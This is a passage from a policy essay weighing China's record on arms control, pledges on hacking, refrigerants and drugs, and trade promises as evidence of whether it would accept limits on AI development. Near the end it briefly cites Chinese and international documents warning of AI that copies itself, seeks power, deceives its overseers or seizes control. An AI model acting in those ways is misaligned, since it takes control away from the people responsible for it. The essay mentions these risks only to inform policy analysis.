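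- In 2002 China published rules and a control list for missile exports. It applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

American intelligence agencies concluded that China had supplied Pakistan with M-11 missiles as well as parts. The best defence of China's conduct is that its early promises were vague and it read them narrowly, but that defence gets weaker with each new round of promises.

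American conduct also affected this record. In 1982 the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but in 1992 it agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. Chinese officials came to treat their own restraint on missiles as something to trade for American restraint on arms sales to Taiwan.

Sanctions have continued since 2002, usually against companies. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the United States penalised three Chinese entities in 2021 for supplying Iran, North Korea and Syria with goods that could help them build missiles. From 2023, the United States also penalised several Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme. Such cases may show that Beijing approves of the sales, doesn't try hard to stop them, or can't police its exporters.

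In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros, a political scientist who later advised President Obama on Asia, found that China's record showed real but uneven improvement between 1980 and 2004, and that American pressure and incentives played a large part. China improved more on nuclear exports than on missile exports. One plausible reason is that the nuclear rules belonged to a treaty that China had joined and came to value, while a group of mostly Western states had written the missile guidelines without China. China's interests also changed over these years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement American policy caused.

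### The laboratory exchanges

In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with their Chinese counterparts on how to guard nuclear material, keep account of it, and verify a test ban. Neither side promised to limit anything. In 1998 the laboratories jointly demonstrated equipment for this work at a research institute in Beijing.

The exchanges ended in 1999, after a US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China denied it. American intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secret weapons information through espionage, but could not tell how much this had contributed to its newer warheads. Work on nuclear security resumed in the following decade, and in 2016 the two countries opened a training centre in Beijing. The exchanges show that weapons scientists from both countries could develop monitoring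 tools together, but that a scandal over something else could end their work.

### The ban on nuclear tests

China came closest to limiting its own weapons when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, as did the United States. China had carried out 45 tests by then, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). The United States had carried out 1,054, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez). China therefore agreed to stop testing with far less test data than the United States, although it finished a last series of tests before signing.

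The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have yet to ratify it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. China says it wants the treaty to enter into force soon, but has not ratified it in 30 years. Both governments say they observe voluntary moratoriums on nuclear testing.

The test-ban treaty's monitoring network is already operating, with 307 of its 337 planned facilities certified. It can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that China has agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, and has built all but one station. Six of the stations it lists are certified. The ministry also says that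 China has been the second-largest contributor to the test-ban treaty's budget since 2020.

### Did China test in secret in 2020?

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, accused China of carrying out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to DiNanno, China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock.

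American officials had moved towards this accusation over several years. Liang quotes a 2019 report in which the State Department said that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not conclude that China had broken the treaty. In April 2025 the Department reported no new problem, only a continuing concern about secrecy.

DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 GMT, and that the signal looked to him like a single explosion, not mining. According to SpaceWar, he put the yield at about 10 tonnes if the device was in hard rock that carried the full shock. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific review which found that decoupling, or setting off the device in a cavity in rock, could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A decoupled test with the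 same signal would have had a true yield of about 200 to 400 tonnes.

China called the accusation groundless and said the United States had invented it as a pretext for resuming its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that America would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making his allegation. By August 2026 Yeaw was using the suspected tests to justify American preparations, as Salem (2026) reports in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*. The accusation was clearly useful to Washington, but this doesn't show that it is false.

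The treaty's monitoring body, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), said on 6 February that its network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test at that time (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February, it reported "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tonnes, but said that it could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone (CTBTO, 2026). The coordinates it gave are roughly 60 km apart, which would be odd for a single explosion, although signals this faint are hard to locate.

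Independent analysts have not settled the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region that could fit an explosion, but said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation because natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They add that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that no other government had confirmed the charge.

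An explosion is plausible on this evidence, but nobody outside the American government has shown that it was nuclear. The United States may have better evidence that it keeps secret.

Inspectors could have helped, but they can visit only after the treaty enters into force, and both governments have delayed that. The United States also says that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nur test site as those the United States allows near its own site in Nevada, according to Newsday. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the United States, Russia and China let one another visit their test sites.

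A test this small would also have had limited value. According to the 2012 review, explosions below 100 tonnes are useful for checking the safety of warheads and developing simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes can help improve more advanced designs. The network is best at detecting the largest violations, and would almost certainly have caught a return to full-scale testing.

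### The anti-satellite test of 2007

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile. The impact left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. China gave no warning and took 12 days to confirm the test publicly.

No treaty banned such tests. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China had joined, members are supposed to consult others before doing anything that might cause harmful interference in space, but China consulted nobody. Other countries found out without inspectors because radars track objects in orbit.

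The United States destroyed a satellite in a test in 1985 and shot down another in 2008, this time with advance notice and at a low altitude, so most of the debris soon fell back to Earth. In 2022 it promised to carry out no more destructive tests with missiles launched from the ground, and 155 states backed a United Nations resolution calling on others to do the same. China and Russia voted against it. They prefer their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which has no verification measures and would not have covered the missile China used to destroy a satellite in 2007. China has not destroyed another satellite since, so it may have learned from the reaction, but it has not ruled out doing so again.

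### Why China refuses limits on its arsenal

In 2019, President Trump proposed that China join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) reports that China has rejected the idea ever since. Beijing argues that the United States and Russia should first make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts. Until then, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs considers it "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to take part. The ministry says that all nuclear powers should join talks "when conditions are ripe", but doesn't say how large the American and Russian cuts would have to be.

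The difference in size is real. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives these estimates for January 2026:

| Warheads | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable stockpile | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Of these, deployed | 34 | 1,770 | 1,796 |

News reports often credit the United States and Russia with more than 5,000 warheads each, because they include retired ones.

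But the gap is shrinking. Around 2020, outside experts estimated that China had a little over 300 warheads, so the United States led by roughly 12 to 1. The ratio is now about 6 to 1. The Pentagon projects that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The United States would then have fewer than four warheads for each Chinese one if its own stockpile stayed the same.

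It is less clear how fast China is building warheads now. Euromaidan Press' *SIPRI* reports that the institute's estimate of China's warheads jumped by 100 in one year, to 600. The next year it rose by only 20. To reach 1,000 by January 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year. The institute revises its estimates as it gets new information, so the change from one edition to the next is only a rough guide to how many warheads China built. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) still calls China's expansion the fastest in the world. It adds that China could have as many intercontinental missiles as the United States or Russia by about 2030, although 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either country's stockpile.

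The growth of China's nuclear arsenal weakens part of Beijing's case. The foreign ministry says China keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires and will never enter an arms race. An arsenal can double and still be a minimum if the threat has grown, and Chinese officials point to American missile defences, which could stop the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. But this minimum doesn't reassure other countries, because China can raise it whenever it feels less safe.

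China's smaller arsenal gives Beijing a reason to refuse a freeze, which would lock in its inferiority, but not to refuse every kind of limit. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The same ceiling for China would be more than twice its entire stockpile. Beijing might still object to the inspections that came with such a ceiling, or want to keep the option of exceeding it. China is also behind in computing power, so it has a similar reason to resist a freeze there, which would lock in its disadvantage.

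The argument from China's smaller arsenal is weakest against measures that don't limit the number of weapons. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, the first in almost five years. The Americans proposed modest steps to reduce risk, such as notice of missile launches, and later complained that they had received no substantive answer. In July 2024 China suspended the talks in protest at continued American arms sales to Taiwan, a reason unrelated to the size of its arsenal. China still gave the United States some notice of a long-range missile test that September, and in November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

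Beijing has a better argument on openness. The foreign ministry says that countries with different forces should disclose different amounts. A small arsenal depends more on hiding, because an enemy that knew where every missile was might try to destroy them all at once. That is a reason to keep locations secret, but not to refuse launch notices or a hotline.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 1994 it sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty under which all five would make the same promise. The United States has never accepted this, partly because it threatens nuclear retaliation to protect its allies. Nobody could verify such a promise in advance, so China's preferred agreement would require more trust than the limits it rejects.

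### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia said it would keep its forces steady for now if the United States did the same. DiNanno said the United States would expand its forces only if the President ordered it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* mentions a report that negotiators had discussed an informal understanding, but Yeaw said he knew of no such agreement.

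At a conference on the NPT that spring, the United States proposed talks among several nuclear powers on transparency, risk reduction and testing. China's chief disarmament official replied that his country had "no interest" because Washington wanted to shift responsibility for disarmament to others, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). Russia also rejected the talks, and both countries urged Washington to consider a Russian proposal to respect the old treaty's limits for another year. Trump raised "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and said he got a very positive response but no commitment.

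Nuclear arms were on the agenda when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders have done for decades. He also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

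The joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has one point on arms control. It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but contains no limits, inspections or dates. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, thought the most the summit could do was open the way to longer negotiations.

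Even so, China's position had moved a little. In April it had no interest in talks about risk with the other nuclear powers, but in November its president promised to hold them with two of those powers. China still demands that the United States and Russia make large cuts before it accepts any limit of its own.

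## China's record on technology, environmental and trade promises

In arms control, outsiders often could not tell whether China had kept its promises, because the treaties had no inspectors or the disputed events were small and secret. China's promises on commercial hacking, a banned refrigerant, synthetic drugs and purchases of American goods are easier to check. In most of these cases, people outside the Chinese government measured what happened afterwards.

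### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack foreign companies for trade secrets and other intellectual property to help their own companies compete, or knowingly back anyone who did. The pledge did not bar either government from hacking the other for military and political secrets.

Xi agreed after more than two years of growing American pressure, described in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye. In February 2013 Mandiant, a security firm that FireEye later bought, publicly blamed a Chinese army unit for years of theft from companies. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with this kind of hacking, their first such charges against employees of a foreign state. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers,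 and late that summer newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. A week before Xi's visit Obama said the measures would "put significant strains" on relations if China did not resolve the problem.

FireEye found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 in the United States, by 72 groups that it suspected of working in or for China. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. The monthly counts add up to far more than 262 because a long break-in is counted in every month it stays active.

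Almost half of this decline had happened by July 2015, two months before the pledge. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten active break-ins a month from autumn 2015, so most of the decline had happened by about the time the two presidents met. FireEye called the pledge "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

FireEye could count only break-ins on networks that it protected or investigated. Victims often took months to discover a break-in, so the figures it published in June 2016 were probably too low for the most recent months. Hackers who had learned to hide better would also have dropped out of the data.

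The counts also combine commercial theft with ordinary spying, and only commercial theft would have broken the pledge. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge. The victims included semiconductor makers and an American healthcare organisation. In several cases FireEye saw no theft. In one case, hackers gathered files on navigation software, which could have helped either a company or an army. Despite these cases, security executives and government advisers told Reuters in June 2016 that China appeared to be keeping the pledge, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

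Some Obama officials saw the decline in Chinese hacking as proof that American pressure had worked, according to MIT Technology Review. FireEye attributed it partly to that pressure and to public exposure, but also partly to Xi, who was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. If Xi's reforms mattered most, he gave up little by making the pledge, because he already wanted much of this hacking to stop.

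The timing gives the American explanation some support. The decline began soon after prosecutors charged the five officers. According to NDTV, the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, when sanctions looked likely. The threat of sanctions probably did more to reduce the hacking than the pledge that followed. FireEye suspected that China might also have held its hackers back that summer to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit.

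American officials later concluded that commercial theft had resumed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was violating the agreement. The next month prosecutors charged two men with acting in association with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 technology companies. China denied it. According to the indictment, part of this campaign began in about 2014, so some of the theft may never have stopped.

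By then the two countries were also in a trade war, and the United States had put tariffs on about half of what it bought from China. China may have felt it had less to lose from new sanctions (a lower *L* in the earlier inequality). But the record would look the same if the hackers had simply become harder to catch after 2015 and then made mistakes in 2018.

### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

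At the same press conference in September 2015, Xi said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where China had been building artificial islands on reefs. In December 2016 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published satellite images of what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns on all seven of China's outposts. In 2018 American officials said that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them.

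Chinese officials reply that any country may defend its own territory, and that it is American warships that militarise the sea. Xi's wording also gave him some leeway, since he described an intention without defining militarisation or setting a deadline. But missile batteries are hard to reconcile with any ordinary reading of what he said.

Satellites showed the construction at each stage, but the United States responded late and mildly. It withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise in 2018, and in 2020, after the bases were finished, it restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies that had helped build the islands.

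### The banned refrigerant CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used in cooling equipment and to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country has joined, ended its legal production worldwide by 2010. China joined the treaty in 1991. In *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, Yang (2024) describes China as the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting substances and the main beneficiary of a fund that helps developing countries switch to other chemicals.

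Scientists discovered the cheating by measuring CFC-11 in the atmosphere. Old foam and refrigerators leak the gas for decades, but once production stops, its concentration should fall faster each year. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. In May 2018, researchers led by the American atmospheric agency NOAA reported that annual worldwide emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes and that the source was probably in East Asia.

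In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used readings from two stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Clean ocean air gives each station a background level, and air that has passed over a source contains more of the gas. The researchers used computer models of the wind to trace this air back along its route, then worked out which map of emissions would best reproduce all the readings, a method called inverse modelling.

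Many of the same scientists published new measurements in 2021. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | Eastern China | World |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 56 ± 10 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 15 ± 4 | 70 ± 10 |
| 2019 | 5 ± 1 | 52 ± 10 |

Emissions from eastern China roughly doubled, accounting for about half of the worldwide increase, then fell back to their earlier level or below it. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world have no suitable stations. Even China is only partly covered, since the Gosan and Hateruma stations mainly detect emissions from an eastern area with about 35% of its population.

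Illegal producers made more CFC-11 than was emitted, because most of the gas stays in the foam for years. Experts working for the treaty estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year.

#### How China responded

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent undercover investigators to Chinese foam makers and reported that 18 companies in 10 provinces were using CFC-11. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation called the accusations baseless and urged other countries to condemn the report, but praised the scientific article that had revealed the emissions.

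China's conduct then changed quickly. According to Yang, inspectors checked 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. They found CFC-11 in ten companies' products and discovered two illegal production sites. In November China told the other members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It ran a second round of inspections in 2019, offered rewards to informants and later raised the penalties. It also invited the campaign group it had denounced to discuss enforcement.

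Yang attributes the cheating to private firms and weak oversight. China tightened fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began to phase out the legal replacement for CFC-11. The replacement became more expensive, and some foam makers secretly went back to the banned gas. These firms were numerous and mostly small, and inspectors had no procedures for finding a substance the government believed was gone. No public evidence shows that Beijing ordered or approved the production, but the treaty still made Beijing responsible for stopping it.

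Chinese authorities found surprisingly little CFC-11. Official figures put seizures at 84 tonnes from 2010 to mid-2018 and 29.9 tonnes in the rest of 2018, according to *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The total is about one day's output at the lower estimate of worldwide production. A campaigner quoted in the trade publication Cooling Post said the three sites China eventually found were too small to explain the estimates. Perhaps many producers shut down before inspectors reached them, or officials did not report everything they found.

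The announcement of the problem by outside scientists in May 2018 clearly led to the inspections and new rules, but it may not have started the decline in CFC-11 production. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that production dropped during 2017 and 2018, and the drop may have begun before the announcement.

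China received no formal penalty, but it had a reputation to protect and benefited from the treaty's fund. At the July meeting, Japan said it might struggle to keep up its contributions if countries receiving the money were still producing CFC-11.

Later evidence is mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses readings from three stations inside China to estimate that the country's emissions of CFC-12, a related gas, fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024. But Yang reports that since 2022 China has again been a leading suspect, now for unexpected emissions of HFC-23, another controlled gas.

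A similar breach of an AI agreement would be a Chinese company exceeding a compute limit without Beijing's approval. The CFC-11 case is fairly good evidence that Beijing might act once other countries could show such a breach. It is much weaker evidence that they could show one, because CFC-11 drifts across borders and can be detected abroad, whereas a data centre releases nothing into the air that reveals what its chips are computing.

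### Fentanyl and its ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed several hundred thousand Americans, and in the 2010s much of the American supply came directly from China. Chinese law banned individual drugs by name, so chemists could evade the bans by slightly altering the molecule. In December 2018 Xi promised President Trump that China would control fentanyl-type drugs as a class, and the rule took effect on 1 May 2019. The United States had only a temporary rule of this kind until 2025.

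American officials agree that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China then fell sharply. But American deaths from synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to almost 74,000 in 2022. Chinese suppliers had switched to selling precursors, the chemicals from which fentanyl is made, to Mexican criminal groups. Many precursors have legal uses, and when a government bans one, chemists can often start from another.

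China kept its promise, but the promise did not cover the substitute. An AI agreement that limited only one kind of chip or training run could fail in the same way.

China has moved more slowly on precursors, and its help has depended on its relations with Washington. It suspended cooperation on drugs in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. It resumed cooperation in November 2023, when the United States lifted restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory. In September 2024 China put controls on three precursors that a United Nations commission had voted to control in March 2022. A year later Trump halved a tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, from 20% to 10%, in return for a promise of stronger action.

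It is disputed whether the Chinese government tolerates the remaining trade or polices it weakly. In April 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that China had given tax rebates to exporters of fentanyl-type drugs and precursors, including some illegal in China. The Chinese government denies supporting the trade and says the United States should reduce its demand for drugs.

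### Gene-edited babies

China has also stopped some scientific work without a foreign agreement. In November 2018 a journalist revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was trying to create babies with edited genes. He then announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment as dangerous and medically unnecessary.

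The authorities stopped his research within days. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, and it also convicted two colleagues. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such experiments since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, so China added one to its criminal law. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo faces up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

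This is good evidence that Beijing can stop researchers once it decides to. It is weaker evidence that the government would notice them quickly. He Jiankui had recruited couples and edited embryos over many months, and according to the court he had used forged ethics documents. China also gave up little by stopping him, since few governments saw gene-edited babies as a source of military or economic power. Holding back its leading AI companies would be a much bigger sacrifice.

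### Trade promises in 2020 and 2026

Trade deals test more directly whether the state keeps its promises, because state companies and officials can do much of the buying. In January 2020 China and the United States signed the "phase one" agreement, which paused their trade war. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over the next two years than it would have bought at the 2017 rate.

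Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, found from trade data that China bought a little under 60% of the total it had promised, which was less than it had bought before the trade war. It bought none of the extra $200 billion. China came closest on farm goods, at about 83% of the target, and reached less than 40% on energy.

Bad faith does not explain all of this shortfall. The target was very ambitious, and the pandemic began within weeks of the signing. Sales of American aircraft also suffered because regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. But China had agreed to the target, and it increased its purchases from some other countries during the same period.

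China did better on promises that only required new rules. The American government reported that by October 2020 China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade, such as approving more American meat plants. The agreement allowed the United States to impose new tariffs if China fell short, but it imposed none over the missed purchases.

China's newer promises are less precise. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, China agreed in principle to make major purchases of American farm goods, energy and aircraft, according to Wang in *Few deals from Trump-Xi summit, but it's the underlying shift that matters*. The two governments issued no joint statement. The Indian Express' *At Beijing summit, both Trump, Xi got what they came for* notes that the American account stressed these purchases, while the Chinese account left out most of the specifics.

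The leaders also discussed rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. China dominates the refining of these metals. *Trump claims triumph in Beijing, while Xi Jinping smiles* (Spector, 2026) describes the result as "a kind of tacit agreement" that China would not interrupt supplies.

*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by AsiaOne, reports that by late November China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Rare-earth shipments were also still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

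Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted in the analysis, says this is deliberate. He says the Chinese have learned that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once" and will proceed step by step. Holding something back gives Beijing leverage if Washington takes a harder line. It also makes slow delivery hard to interpret, because a government waiting for the other side to do its part looks much like one that never intends to finish.

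The United States has given China reasons to wait. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a US rule took effect that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. China has threatened to retaliate against such measures, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January unless they extend it.

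## What China says and does about limits on AI

Premise 2 is that China would not agree to a slowdown. China's record on missiles, refrigerants and soybeans is only indirect evidence for this. The rules and declarations on AI that Chinese officials have written and signed over several years are more direct evidence, but they are easy to misread. A government can warn that AI is dangerous without regulating it, regulate it at home without accepting an international agreement, and agree to a hotline without giving up any chips. Only an agreement to limit how fast capabilities grow would refute premise 2 outright, and neither China nor the United States has ever made one.

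### Declarations on AI risk

In November 2023, China and the United States were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but did not agree to any limits on AI. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to test new models before release. China was not at that session and did not join the agreement.

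At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries agreed to work out thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe. China took part but did not sign. The ministers left the thresholds themselves for later, but this was the closest any of these summits came to a limit on capability, so China's decision not to sign is some evidence for premise 2. The Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government, joining 15 other companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

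A separate series of summits deals with military AI. China endorsed a general call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed "blueprint" of 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 85 governments signed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons.

| Meeting | Subject | China signed | United States signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Yes | Yes |
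| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI safety | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI safety, risk thresholds | No | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in general | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | No | No |

None of these documents is legally binding. China has signed the general ones but not the detailed ones. The United States signed all those issued under President Biden and has refused both issued since President Trump returned to office. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

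China also defines its commitments narrowly. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, impossible to stop once launched, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban would require China to give up very little.

### China's plan for governing AI worldwide

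Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang followed it with an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The plan supports safety testing and stricter management of riskier systems, but also faster construction of data centres, networks and power supplies. Three days earlier the White House had published its own plan, *Winning the Race*, which also called for faster construction, and neither government proposed a limit on AI capabilities.

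Much of China's AI diplomacy is about who gets to use the technology. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. This offer appeals to countries that cannot afford American systems, but it is hard to reconcile with a slowdown. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. China could keep sharing older models while accepting a limit on the most advanced ones, but it has not proposed this.

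### Rules at home

China began regulating AI products earlier than most countries. Its rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's safety and file the results with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, the internet regulator had registered 346 services. Technical guidance lists 31 kinds of risk for developers to test for, many of them political, such as content that undermines state power. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

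These rules give Beijing broad power over what reaches the public but little power over how fast companies develop AI. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a developer could train a far more capable model and use it internally without falling under them. People who fear AI that helps build its successors worry about exactly this activity. The government also softened the rules between the first draft and the final version. It included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. That August, it set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027.

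Chinese officials have expressed concern about losing control of AI. In September 2024 a standards committee under China's internet regulator published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. A second version, also voluntary, was published a year later and recommended emergency mechanisms for shutting systems down.

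The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who calls for it does not necessarily share Amodei's fears. In September 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to manage AI "security risks", according to the Los Angeles Times. He may have meant runaway AI, foreign spies, political unrest or all of these.

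China's domestic record suggests that Beijing could impose a slowdown on its companies if it wanted to. It already has a regulator and a registration system, and its companies are used to asking permission. So far it has used these controls mainly to regulate content, while pushing for faster adoption of AI.

### What Chinese scientists have endorsed

The most ambitious Chinese statements come from scientists. At a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not help build weapons of mass destruction, deceive the people responsible for it, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods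 behind modern AI. In Venice that September, the group called for research into ways to verify that states and developers keep their safety commitments.

In October 2025 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Such a ban would go well beyond what Amodei proposes.

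Some of these scientists have influence in Beijing. Xue Lan, who signed the red lines, chaired a government expert committee on AI governance. The authorities tolerated these statements, which suggests that the subject is not taboo. But the scientists signed as individuals and committed nobody else, and many of the Western signatories have had little success persuading their own governments. The statements show that both countries have experts who could draft an agreement together, but they are weaker evidence of whether Xi would sign it.

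### Talks under President Biden

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The talks may still have helped to produce the agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi reached it in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments included it in their published accounts. The promise was narrow, nobody can verify it, and it probably required neither side to give up anything, since neither was known to want a machine making that decision. But it showed that China would accept a specific limit on the use of AI when the limit applied equally to both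 countries and did not affect their arsenals.

### The reply to Amodei

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September 2026, two days after he published it. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said all parties should work together on AI and that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt its governance. In the remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

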